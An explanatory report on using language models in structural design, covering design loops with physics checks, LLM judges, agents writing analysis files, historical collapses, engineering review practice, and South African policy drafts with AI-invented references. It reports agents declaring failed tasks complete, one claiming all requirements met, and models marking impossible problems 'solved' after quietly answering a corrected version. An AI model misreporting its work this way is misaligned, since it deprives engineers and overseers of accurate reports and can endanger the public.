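The language model reads the brief and chooses a starting arrangement, such as a plain frame or a frame with a core. The structural program then tests it with the thickest columns allowed, 2.5 metres square. If the design passes, the loop halves the range of sizes until it finds the thinnest columns that still pass, which takes at most six steps for 45 possible sizes.

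If even the thickest columns fail, the program lists the requirements the design failed to meet, and the model picks one change, such as adding a wall or making the beams deeper. If the agent has found no acceptable design after three changes or 15 calculations, it stops and reports this.

For each requirement in the code, the program calculates a safety margin:

**margin = (limit − demand) / limit**

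The demand is the value the program predicts, such as how far one floor moves sideways relative to the floor below. The formula changes sign where the building code sets a minimum instead of a maximum. A margin of zero or more means the design meets the requirement.

Here are two versions of an invented twelve-storey building, the second with thicker columns:

| Requirement | Limit | First design | Margin | Second design | Margin |
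|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement per storey | at most 10 mm | 8 mm | +0.20 | 7.5 mm | +0.25 |
| Twisting ratio | at most 1.40 | 1.26 | +0.10 | 1.26 | +0.10 |
| Stiffness relative to weight | at least 1.40 | 1.33 | −0.05 | 1.47 | +0.05 |

The first design has a positive average margin of about 0.08, but the program rejects it because its worst margin is −0.05. A building that is too flexible for its weight can become unstable even if it twists little. The second design passes because its worst margin is +0.05. The loop searches for the thinnest columns that pass, so the designs it accepts will tend to have small margins.

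### A language model as the judge

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the results depended on the judge by running 60 of the buildings three times each with a language model as the judge instead of the structural program. The model received the brief, the code limits and the dimensions of the design, but none of the program's calculations. The structural program then checked every design the model had accepted.

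| Judge | Accepted, out of 180 | Actually passed | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural program | 140 (77.78%) | 140 (77.78%) | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also proposed the designs | 89 (49.44%) | 37 (20.56%) | 58.43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model | 72 (40.00%) | 31 (17.22%) | 56.94% |

The perfect match in the first row is guaranteed because the same program judged the designs and did the final check. The number of passing designs is more informative. The loop produced 140 with the program as judge and 37 with the language model. When the language model wrongly accepted a design, the search ended before the loop had found a good one. The language model also made the loop repair the wrong things, which used about 44% of the calculations.

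Jiang and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can't make up for having no access to the physics. The results fit that conclusion, but the experiment changed both who made the decision and whether it was based on a calculation. A human engineer would also need more than a tower's dimensions to certify it.

Another part of the study partly separates the two. The researchers ran Claude Code and Codex, coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, on the same Chinese models as the loop. These agents could call the structural program, but they decided themselves when to stop and which design to submit. With the model GLM 5.2 Fast, 86.9% of Claude Code's attempts passed the program's check, compared with 76.9% of the loop's. A language model that can see the calculations may therefore choose well.

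However, the coding agents' results depended heavily on the model. Codex passed 83.3% of the time with GLM 5.2 Fast and 14.1% with Qwen3.8-Flash, while the loop passed between 76.9% and 91.3% of the time with each of the four models. Some of Codex's failures were time-outs and missing answers, which are weak evidence about its judgement.

Agents working in professional software also misjudge their own results. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 306 tasks in programs for engineering, electronics and 3D graphics. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 points out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. Opus 5 had declared the job complete in 74% of its failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 87%. One agent reported that it had met every requirement, although it had given a mounting hole a role that didn't match the circuit board.

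These results support the principle that whoever proposes a design should not also decide whether to accept it. An agent that misinterprets a requirement is likely to repeat the error when checking its own work. The structural program recalculates the building's behaviour from its dimensions, so the model's written justification for a design cannot change the result.

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on 44 smaller structures, from single beams to four-storey frames. When DeepSeek V4 designed them in one attempt, 56.8% of the designs met the limits. Giving the model tools or dividing the work among five agents did not change that figure. It rose to 98.6% when a structural check sent each violation back for repair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well in the same loop, but was tested in only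 15 runs.

About six of the 440 runs with the repair loop still failed, and the system marked those designs as failed and left the decision to the engineer. Designs made with the loop also used 5.8% less material, and their average minimum safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. A factor of 6.7 is still ample, and reducing waste is part of good design, but the lower factor leaves less margin for anything the check doesn't cover.

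### What later checks removed

Jiang and colleagues checked the finished designs in three ways that the loop had not used. The first check simulated a recorded earthquake, scaled to the building's site, and the second simulated gusts of wind from ten-minute records. The third applied a rule from the Chinese codes that a beam's clear length between its columns must be at least four times its depth, because short, deep beams can fail suddenly.

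A second version of the experiment had the beam rule built into the loop. Both versions used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The percentages are of all 390 attempts.

| Check | Beam rule applied afterwards | Beam rule inside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Structural program | 91.3% | 61.5% |
| Program and earthquake test | 60.8% | 51.8% |
| Program and wind test | 70.0% | 53.6% |
| Program and beam rule | 46.4% | 61.5% |
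| Everything | 35.6% | 45.4% |

In the first version, almost half of the designs that passed the program's checks broke the beam rule, which the program didn't check. This happened because the loop thickened the columns before it changed the layout. Thicker columns improved the margins that the program checked, but they also made the beams deeper and shorter. In these simplified buildings, the columns stand about 6 metres apart, and a beam's depth is normally 0.8 times the width of the column. Columns 1.40 metres wide therefore go with beams 1.12 metres deep and 4.60 metres long, a length-to-depth ratio of 4.1. With columns 1.45 metres wide, the beams are 1.16 metres deep and 4.55 metres long, and the ratio drops to 3.9, which breaks the rule.

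The coding agents had the same problem. On a separate set of 59 easier buildings, 43% to 51% of their otherwise acceptable designs broke the beam rule, compared with 72% of the loop's.

Building the rule into the loop lowered the share of designs that the program accepted by about 30 percentage points, but raised the share that passed every check by almost 10 points. The designs also used about 10% less concrete. An engineering firm that compared the two versions only by the program's acceptance rate would choose the worse one.

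Even the better version passed everything in fewer than half its attempts, and no other combination of system and model in the study did as well. The missing beam rule was easy to add once the researchers noticed it. But a building code contains many more rules, and a loop that searches for the cheapest acceptable design may break any that its program leaves out.

The earthquake and wind tests are also not fully independent of the loop. They use the same simplified frame, so any error in the frame will also affect the tests. The frame is elastic, meaning it always springs back, but real concrete cracks, and a strong earthquake can damage it permanently. The earthquake test shakes the building in only one direction. The program also doesn't output the forces in individual members, so the researchers couldn't check whether the columns meet the building code's limit on compression. They describe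 the designs as schematic, and no licensed engineer has reviewed them.

The designs came from Kimi K3 and three fast, cheaper models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash and GLM 5.2 Fast). A stronger model might well propose better designs. It might also recognise a badly proportioned beam without a rule to catch it, but nobody has tested this.

The language model did help somewhat. On the 59 easier buildings, the loop and an exhaustive search without AI both found acceptable designs in 98.3% of cases, but the loop used 56% of its allowance of calculations, while the search used almost all of it. About 72% of the loop's designs passed the wind test, compared with 19% to 31% of those from searches without AI. The loop's designs also contained 5.7% more concrete, which may partly explain why more of them passed.

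### When AI writes the structural model

In *Vibe Building*, ordinary code turned the language model's choices into the frame that the program analysed. Other researchers have had language models write the program's input directly. If that input describes the wrong structure, the program will correctly calculate how that structure behaves, but the answer will be wrong for the real one.

*Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could turn written descriptions of 20 flat frames into input files for structural analysis programs. In the open-source program OpenSees, 51% of GPT-5.2's files ran, but only 18% gave the right forces. About two thirds of the files that ran therefore described the wrong structure. In one, a beam ran straight across the frame at a level where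 the middle section had no storey. Gemini 3 Pro was right 79% of the time, and all of its files that ran were correct. Neither model produced a correct file for the commercial programs SAP2000 and ETABS.

Three-dimensional frames were harder still. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 runs each of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in SAP2000, and neither model got a single frame right. Most of these failures would do little harm in an office, because an engineer would see an error message as soon as the import failed. SAP2000 imported only 4% of GPT-5.4's files and 47% of Gemini's, and the others often failed because a table had the wrong name.

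The same research group did much better by dividing the work among several agents, even though these ran on older open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. In *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one agent placed the joints, another connected the members and a third added the loads. Ordinary code also checked for duplicate joints and for members that connected to nothing. The system was correct in all ten runs for 18 of the 20 flat frames, and in nine of ten for the other two. A similar system was correct in 90% of runs on the three-dimensional frames.

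The remaining failures there were more dangerous. The agents had left out loads, added loads that weren't in the description or given columns the properties of beams. Files with these errors can run normally and produce plausible numbers. A check for duplicate joints won't find a missing load, just as checking each step of a treatment plan won't reveal a missing referral.

Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *StructureClaw*, tested nine AI models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, on 50 standard analysis tasks, three times each. With general-purpose instructions, the agents produced a structural model in 87.0% of runs, but it matched the reference structure in only 25.0% of runs, and they completed the whole task correctly in 22.0%. A reviewer who checked only that a structural model existed would have accepted nearly four times as many runs as were correct.

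Specialised guidance and checks raised the success rate to 82.9%. GLM-5.2 reached 97.3% and GPT-5.5 91.3%, so the poor results with general-purpose instructions are weak evidence of what the models can do in a well-built system. But across all nine models, only 67.3% of tasks succeeded on all three attempts.

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on textbook mechanics without giving them any tools. Four newer models got every one of the 52 standard problems right: OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and three Claude models from Anthropic (Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). None of the studies of building design or structural modelling described here included those four. They would probably do better than the older models in those studies, but a textbook problem supplies the loads and dimensions, which a designer has to establish first.

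### What a structural program cannot judge

A structural program cannot check whether the loads entered match the building's actual loads. The second version of the invented twelve-storey building passed with a stiffness-to-weight ratio of 1.47, above the minimum of 1.40. If the brief describes offices but the client plans to store paper archives, the building might weigh 10% more than the figure used in the calculation. The actual ratio would then be 1.34, below the minimum, but the report would still show a pass.

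Wrong information about the ground has the same effect. A column that carries 1,800 kilonewtons to a footing 3 metres square presses on the soil with 200 kilonewtons per square metre. If the soil's capacity is entered into the program as 250, the margin is +0.20. If the soil under that corner of the site can bear only 150, the true margin is −0.33, and recalculating from the same input will not reveal the error.

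The AI may also misread a correct brief. Luo and colleagues mention models that confuse a beam's span with its total length, or get the direction of a load wrong. Given a beam with two 12-metre spans, a model might take 12 metres as the total length and design for two 6-metre spans. Bending under an evenly spread load grows with the square of the span, so the design would allow for only a quarter of the real bending and would still pass its checks. Gao and colleagues describe an agent that entered a load as a pressure when the task called for a force.

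*Vibe Building* largely avoided this problem because the researchers already knew the true shape of each building, and judged designs made from sketches or photographs against it. An engineering office has no known shape to check against. Luo and colleagues' system instead draws the structure with its supports and loads, and waits for the user to confirm the drawing before it calculates anything. A halved span should be obvious in the drawing, but a load that is 10% too low would be much harder to spot.

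A language model might notice some bad inputs itself. Yang and Wang took 30 mechanics problems and made a second version of each that was physically impossible. In one, a beam rests on ground that can push up but can't pull down. The loads should lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. The instructions didn't warn the models that a problem might be faulty.

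Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 combined attempts. In all 12 replies the model pointed out the contradiction, and in 11 it then answered a corrected version of the problem and marked the original as "solved". An engineer who reads the whole reply can see what happened, but software that reads only the final status would pass the numbers on.

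The wording of the form greatly affected how often Opus 5 rejected impossible problems. In a later round, it rejected 12 of the 30 when its options were "solved" and "cannot solve", and all 30 when the second option was "flawed" and the form asked for the type of defect and a reason. Some models solved fewer valid problems after the change. Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 of the 30, down from 29. Still, an office that uses AI for calculations could give it a way to report that the brief contradicts itself, and have a person read every such report.

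Such a report can only help with inputs that conflict with one another or with the laws of mechanics. A brief that gives office loads for a future archive contains no such conflict, and neither does a soil report from the wrong end of the site. To find those errors, the engineer responsible for the design has to ask the client what each floor is for and compare the soil values with the borehole records.

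## How structural engineers check computer calculations

Structural engineers relied on computers for decades before language models existed. Some of their worst failures began with a program that calculated correctly from a model that didn't match the real structure. Engineers guard against this with hand calculations, independent reviews and licensing rules. The same safeguards would have to catch an AI's mistakes in a building design, and investigators have documented how they failed in the past.

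### The right answer for the wrong beam

A beam 8 metres long carries an evenly spread load of 20 kilonewtons per metre, or about two tonnes on each metre. It rests on a support at each end, and its ends are free to rotate. The bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, is greatest in the middle. If w is the load per metre and L is the length, it is:

**wL²/8 = 20 × 8² / 8 = 160 kNm**

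An engineer might wrongly model the ends as fixed, as if rigid walls gripped them. The largest moment is then at the ends:

**wL²/12 = 20 × 8² / 12 ≈ 107 kNm**

The arithmetic is correct both times, but the real beam has to resist 50% more bending than the second answer allows for. The safety factors in the building code might cover the difference, but they could not then also cover weak steel or an unexpected load.

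Checking that the supports carry the whole load would not reveal this mistake, because the total load is 160 kilonewtons and each support carries 80 in both models. Checking the sag is more useful, because a beam with free ends sags five times as much as the same beam with fixed ends. Working out wL²/8 on paper would also expose the difference, and the engineer would then have to find out how the builder will connect the beam. CROSS, a British scheme that collects engineers' safety concerns, covers the same sort of assumption in its report *Connection fixity considerations for steel frame modelling*.

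### The Hartford roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under heavy snow at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, a few hours after 5,000 people had left a basketball game. Nobody was hurt. The roof, a grid of steel bars, measured about 110 by 91 metres and stood 25 metres above the arena floor. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) draws on the investigation that the engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates carried out for the city.

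The designers of the Hartford stadium roof chose an unusual arrangement of bars to save money, and used then state-of-the-art computer analysis to confirm that it was safe. Their model included the top and bottom layers and the main diagonals, but left out the smaller members meant to brace the top bars at their midpoints. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* identifies the key problem as the assumption that no more than 4.57 metres of any top bar was free to move sideways. In the finished roof, the outer bars had no effective brace along their full 9.14 metres.

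A slender bar under compression fails by buckling, or bowing sideways. In the standard formula, the load it can carry falls with the square of the length between braces, so doubling that length leaves a quarter of the strength. An engineer could have found the error by looking at a drawing of the joint, asking what stopped the bar from moving sideways and redoing one line of arithmetic. The designers had also underestimated the weight of the frame by about 20%. The roof fell under about half the load it should have been able to carry.

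The output looked sound because it was a full set of forces and movements for the roof as the designers imagined it, and nothing in it pointed to the missing members. But the real roof showed plenty of warning signs. Once the frame was in position, it sagged twice as much as the computer had predicted. The engineers said that differences between theory and reality were to be expected. A subcontractor then found that the outside panels wouldn't fit because the frame had bent so much. The project manager told him to deal with it or be held responsible for the delay, so he cut and remade the supports.

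These experts showed automation bias when they trusted the program over a measurement from the real structure that contradicted it. Nobody else was in a good position to overrule them, because the construction manager had refused to pay for a structural engineer to inspect the work and the city had not required the independent review it usually demanded for projects of this size. Zetlin's investigators thought such a review would probably have found the errors.

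Investigators disagreed about what gave way first. A second firm agreed that there were gross design errors but thought the bars had failed by twisting. A consultant for the architect's insurers blamed a weld, and the designers also disputed Zetlin's findings. Whatever the cause, the sag had been twice the predicted size five years before the collapse.

Martin and Delatte also quote the engineer Henry Petroski, who warned in 1985 that computers make it practical to give every part of a structure the least weight the code allows, which leaves little room for error elsewhere. The AI design loop that searched for the thinnest acceptable columns worked the same way.

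### The Sleipner platform

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea, with a hollow concrete base. On 23 August 1991 the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was testing the base by lowering it into a fjord near Stavanger when workers heard a bang and then a roar like a waterfall. The base sank within 18 minutes.

The base of the Sleipner platform consisted of large cells standing side by side, with small triangular spaces called tricells where they met. Water pressure had broken a tricell wall. The designers had calculated the forces with the finite element method, in which a program divides a structure into small pieces, in this case 23,000, and works out the forces on each. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports the operator's finding that, in the area that failed, the calculated shear forces, which tend to slide one part of a wall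 past the next, were only 53% of the correct values.

The failed wall therefore contained no stirrups, the steel bars that resist shear. A little more steel would have strengthened it. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the builders had continued the stirrups higher up the wall or made certain other bars half a metre longer.

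A simple check could have exposed the error, because the two ends of a wall must together resist the full force of the water on it. For example, if a wall is 4 metres wide and under 60 metres of seawater, the pressure on it is about 600 kilonewtons per square metre. The force on each metre of the wall's height is then 4 × 600 = 2,400 kilonewtons, so each end must resist 1,200. If the program calculates only 53% of that, or 636, the forces at the two ends add up to 1,272 kilonewtons, leaving nearly half of the water's force unaccounted for.

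This check works whether the ends are fixed or free to rotate, so it avoids the assumption that caused the trouble with the beam. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise for engineers based on the accident, notes that engineers can often predict from experience where a structure's critical places are. The forces from a finite element program don't always balance the loads exactly, and NAFEMS lists hand calculation as one way to deal with this. A result from 23,000 pieces looks precise even when the pieces are too large or badly shaped for the part that matters.

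The operator's investigators found that the designers had relied on the computer analysis with few independent evaluations of its results, which made errors hard to detect. But the hand check alone would not have saved the platform. The designers had given the joints between the walls the same shear reinforcement as the walls, without a separate design. The investigators concluded that the design would have been wrong even with the right forces. The builder had reasons to look for another explanation, but its separate investigation reached the same main conclusion. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) adds that full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed that conclusion.

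### Errors that engineers report today

Most modelling errors never bring down a structure, so engineers would learn little from collapses alone. In Britain they can report a mistake or a near miss to CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures). The scheme publishes an edited, anonymous version of the report, with a panel of experts' comments on what went wrong and how to avoid it, according to the Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS*. Anonymity encourages people to admit errors that might otherwise lose them clients.

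The Institution has reviewed over 900 of these reports. According to *Digital reflections* (Lockhart, 2026), 43% involved digital processes. Calculation errors accounted for 22% of all reports, modelling errors for 13% and misuse of monitoring methods for 8%. These three add up to 43%, so they presumably make up the digital total.

The figures show what kinds of things go wrong, but they can't show how often, because engineers choose what to report and nobody counts the designs in which software worked well or prevented a mistake. Since almost every engineer now uses software, even a very safe program would appear in many reports. The figures therefore don't show that computers cause 43% of structural errors, or that engineers would do better without them.

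Errors like the one at Hartford still happen. In report 886, CROSS describes a large house in which a concrete floor slab carried a blockwork wall. The designer had modelled the wall as solid concrete, so in the model it acted as a very stiff beam and helped to hold up the slab. As a result, the builders put in about half the steel that the slab needed. Engineers discovered the error after the wall cracked, and had to prop the slab and add a heavy steel beam underneath.

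The expert panel said that a quick look at the stresses in the modelled wall would have revealed values that made no sense for masonry. The panel was also disturbed that nobody in the office or on site had thought the amount of steel looked odd. In Building Engineer's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling*, another engineer suggests that designers who aren't sure how such a wall will behave enter it in the model only as a weight, which is inconvenient but usually errs on the safe side.

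Sometimes the software itself contains the error. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes an engineer's report that a program's database held wrong data for a steel section. Every office that selects that section in the program will get the same wrong answer. A second engineer who repeats the calculation in the same program will get it too, but one who looks up the section in the manufacturer's printed tables should notice the difference.

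### Personal responsibility and independent checks

In many countries, a licensed engineer has to take personal responsibility for a structural design. NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) quotes Florida's rules, which call this "responsible charge". The engineer must make each decision that could affect public safety, or review and approve it before anyone carries it out, and must consider the alternatives. She then signs and seals the documents. The rules make no exception for decisions that came from a computer, so she is still responsible for an unsafe beam if she relied on a program's calculations.

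A second engineer also checks the design, and the check becomes more independent as the structure becomes more complex. The British standard for major roads has four categories of check, from Category 0, where a colleague can check a simple structure, to Category 3, where a separate organisation checks the design.

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* applies these rules to language models. It advises engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior colleague, but an overconfident one who is unlikely to ask for help. They should check that every equation it supplies is in the design code. They should not use it as an independent checker, and a competent licensed engineer must check the finished work. For Categories 2 and 3, the designer must record which language model was involved, and the checker must not use the same model or any tool built on it.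 Many engineering firms' own AI tools are commercial models under another name, so two firms may use the same model without realising it.

Part of this guidance is out of date. Its warning that language models can't calculate reliably is based on GPT-4's June 2025 description of its own weaknesses, and the newest models have since solved full sets of textbook mechanics problems. The rule against sharing a model is better justified, because even two copies of a very good model will tend to make the same mistakes, just as two engineers using the same faulty steel database will.

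### The Florida bridge

The pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami had a concrete deck and canopy joined by a single line of diagonal and vertical members. On 15 March 2018, while the bridge was under construction, its 53-metre main span fell onto a road that was open to traffic. Six people died and ten were injured. An independent firm had reviewed the plans, and one of its licensed engineers had certified them.

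The NTSB, the federal agency that investigated, traced the collapse to a joint where a diagonal member met the deck. The joint was too weak to resist the diagonal's sideways push. The design firm, FIGG, had built several computer models of the bridge. The ones it used to design this joint gave a sideways push of under 1,000 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). Another of its models gave 2,000. Some difference was normal because the models represented different stages of construction, but the joint had to be strong enough for every stage. FIGG used the lower figure, and the investigators couldn't determine why.

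After the collapse, four federal engineers each modelled the bridge in a different program. Their results for this joint ranged from 1,806 to 1,846 kips. Independent checks should work this way, because engineers using different programs are unlikely to make the same slip or encounter the same software fault, though they could still share a wrong assumption.

FIGG had also overestimated the joint's strength. The weight pressing the diagonal onto the deck creates friction that helps hold the joint, so a cautious designer assumes a low value for that weight. FIGG instead increased it by 25%, which is right only for weight that the structure has to carry. The joint contained 4.8 square inches of steel and needed about 13 more.

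The review should have caught this. Florida required an outside firm to verify the design with different programs and methods rather than only read through the calculations. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review and had not budgeted for an outside firm. When the state insisted on one, Louis Berger offered a very thorough review for $110,000. After two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000, Louis Berger agreed to do the same work for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten.

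It did use a different program, but it modelled only the completed bridge, not the stages of construction, and it didn't check the joints. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time for it had not been agreed. The contract still covered the joints. He nevertheless signed and sealed letters certifying that the plans met all the requirements, and nobody could have known from the letters that the joints were unchecked.

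The missing step was probably small. The reviewer had already calculated the forces in the members of the completed bridge. The diagonal met the deck at an angle of about 32 degrees, so about 85% of the force in it pushed along the deck. The reviewer could have calculated that push with one line of trigonometry, then used a formula in the bridge code to check whether the joint was strong enough to resist it.

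FIGG and the state transport department could also have stopped the review from failing. In 2013 the department had rejected Louis Berger's application to do this type of work, but its website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified. FIGG didn't ask for the official letter of qualification, and the department didn't check its records when the certificates arrived. The state's manual also didn't explicitly require reviewers to check every joint. The NTSB concluded that such a requirement, together with a qualified reviewer, might have prevented the collapse.

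As at Hartford, the structure showed warning signs before it collapsed. The joint cracked with a loud noise three weeks earlier, and the cracks grew to more than 40 times the width engineers usually accept in reinforced concrete. FIGG decided to retighten steel rods inside the diagonal. It did not seek an independent review because it saw this as returning the bridge to an earlier state. But because of the diagonal's angle, tightening the rods pushed the joint sideways about 1.6 times as hard as it clamped the joint down. The span fell just after workers finished retightening the rods.

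All the main parties knew about the cracks and met that morning to discuss them. According to the NTSB, none took responsibility for declaring the cracks unacceptable or acted to close the road. The engineer in responsible charge had the authority to do so but had misjudged the danger. Personal responsibility gives engineers a strong reason to check, but it protects poorly against errors in their own judgement.

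### More designs for each checker

The Hartford, Sleipner and Florida bridge failures are evidence about the people and procedures that would have to catch any errors AI causes in structural design. None of the failures involved AI, so they can't show how often it causes such errors.

AI could put more pressure on checkers by increasing the number of designs. A senior engineer who has 40 hours a week to check ten designs can spend four hours on each. If AI helps her colleagues produce 30 designs a week, each gets 80 minutes. She may then skip some checks, as Louis Berger did when it had less time and money. It did not check the joints, and its certificate looked the same as it would have after a full review. A firm can avoid this by using some of the time that AI saves for more checking, but a client who expects a lower fee may not want to pay for it.

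Junior engineers may also do fewer calculations if AI takes over routine work on beams and columns. Many of them learn from this work what a plausible answer looks like, so firms will need another way to teach it. People in an office and on a building site lacked that sense of scale when they accepted a slab with half the steel it needed. *An ethical framework for AI in structural engineering* (Wala, 2025) lists the erosion of judgement, intuition and technical skills among the risks. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but it seems plausible given that software engineers with an AI assistant learned less from a coding task.

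Firms have begun to report the same concern. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), by the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of an American trade association for engineering companies, draws on a literature review and interviews with 21 people, including leaders of engineering firms, public clients, insurers and licensing officials. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI is changing how engineers develop judgement, and that firms must rethink training and mentoring. They also agreed that the licensed engineer remains responsible however a firm uses AI. Many thought adopting AI too slowly might be the greater risk in the long run.

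The ACEC Research Institute acknowledges that the study can't show how common these views are. The interviewees also rejected the idea that AI will diminish the role of licensed engineers, as one would expect from a profession that sells their services. Their agreement on who is responsible for errors is more useful, because it came from insurers and clients as well as engineers, but it doesn't explain how anyone will find those errors.

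Engineers also have good reason to use AI to find errors. The Florida reviewer skipped the joints because checking them would have taken too long, and a program that could set up those calculations in an hour might have made the full review affordable at $61,000. An AI could also compare a firm's models and flag any joint where one model gives twice the force of another. An engineer could then investigate the difference, so the AI would not have to identify the correct model.

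*Artificial Intelligence and Error Reduction* (2025), by GIRI, a British non-profit that works to reduce construction mistakes, puts the cost of avoidable errors in the UK at £10 billion to £25 billion a year. GIRI sees significant potential for AI to reduce these errors in design, planning and quality control, but warns that AI can also introduce new ones. In July 2025, however, it found that most construction firms were still trying out AI on low-risk work such as documents and meeting notes.

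## Government reports with invented sources

Construction firms treat documents as a low-risk place to try out AI, but a government document can become the basis for a law. Software cannot test a policy the way it can test a structural design, though readers can look up the research that a policy paper cites. Since 2025, readers in several countries have found that some of the cited research did not exist.

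The best-documented case is the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), an 86-page document published for comment on 10 April 2026. It proposed an ethics board, a national AI commission and a regulatory authority, and was meant to be the foundation for later AI regulations. At least six of its 67 references were to articles that did not exist. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft 16 days after its publication.

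Of the 67 references, 28 are comments that organisations such as Microsoft and the City of Cape Town had submitted on an earlier policy framework, though news reports usually call all 67 academic citations. The six invented references make up about 15% of the other 39.

The invented references looked ordinary. One was to a 2022 article about legal frameworks for AI in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, with two authors, a volume, an issue and page numbers. According to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*, the editors of that journal and two others told the news outlet News24 that they had never published the cited articles. The African Mirror's *South Africa's AI policy cited fake research, created by AI* adds that some of the cited journals don't exist. A language model that writes a reference without looking it up predicts what a plausible one would look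 like, so the format is usually correct.

### How the draft passed its reviews

Officials did desk research, drew on 32 submissions and consulted academics, companies, civil society groups and other departments. Malatsi said he reviewed the text "a lot of times", in an interview quoted in MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026). Cabinet approved it on 25 March. On 9 April the department's acting head signed the foreword and Malatsi signed the notice of publication.

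The drafters, their senior officials, the minister and the Cabinet could all have caught the invented sources. According to ITWeb, Malatsi later told Parliament that no one had raised concerns at any stage and that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference".

People who read only the policy text have no chance of noticing an invented reference, so four such reviews are no better than one. If each of the four groups had independently had an even chance of noticing each invented reference, only one in 16 would have got through. Each group may also have assumed that an earlier one had checked the references, much as people in Florida relied on a certificate for a bridge whose joints the reviewer had never examined.

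Outsiders found the errors within two weeks. An organisation called Article One had been asking Malatsi for more time to comment on the draft, as its letter-writer recounts in GroundUp's *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*. On 24 April it sent him a list of the six references, and News24 published its own findings the next day. The department had replied to News24's request for proof that the articles existed by saying it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies", according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. Public comment exposed errors that the internal reviews had missed, but a policy on a duller subject might not have attracted such careful readers.

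### What happened to the officials and the policy

The department suspended two officials in early May while it investigated. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary hearing on 26 May that the two had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the draft without telling anyone. She also traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but did not confirm that the invented ones came from it. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because all six invented titles mention South Africa. A language model might have changed the country while adapting the text, or made up the references entirely.

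Members of Parliament worried that the two officials would become scapegoats for everyone who had approved the document. Malatsi conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". Jordan-Dyani stressed that suspension was not a finding of guilt and that disciplinary hearings would begin within weeks.

Replacing the policy has been slow. The Cabinet approved the draft's withdrawal on 5 June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). The withdrawal took legal effect on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments (Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, 2026). Malatsi appointed seven unpaid experts to review the new draft, while his department remained responsible for writing it. The department planned to publish the new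 version in January 2027, but the date slipped to March (Whitehead, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, 2026). In November, the officials responsible told Parliament that they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft (Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, 2026). The delay of almost a year may well do more harm than the six references would have done.

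### When the text stays the same

A second South African department kept its policy despite a much worse bibliography. News24 found that 102 of the 148 references in the Department of Home Affairs' white paper on citizenship and immigration were fake, according to allAfrica. In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department said that someone seemed to have generated the list after the text was written and attached it, since the text never cites it. The department withdrew the list but said the text still accurately reflected the government's position.

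This is a good defence of the text, because references added after the writing was finished cannot have misled the writers. But it also applies to the 46 references that News24 did not call fake, so the department in effect admitted that none of the listed research had shaped the policy. The policy may not have needed any, because much of it consists of political choices and the results of consultation. If so, the list misled readers about how much research lay behind those choices.

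The AI policy may have a milder form of the same problem. None of the six invented articles appears in its first 24 footnotes. But nobody seems to have checked those footnotes against the reference list, since one cites a 2008 article and the list instead has a 2023 article by the same author.

Lawyers at the firm Fasken, in *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, expected the policy's direction to change little once the department had dealt with the citations, because the government's 2024 framework still stood. According to TechCentral, the expert panel may recommend revisions or removals, but it is also tasked with replacing the flawed citations. Replacing a citation is a weak test of a claim, because on most policy questions someone looking for an article that supports a finished sentence will find one.

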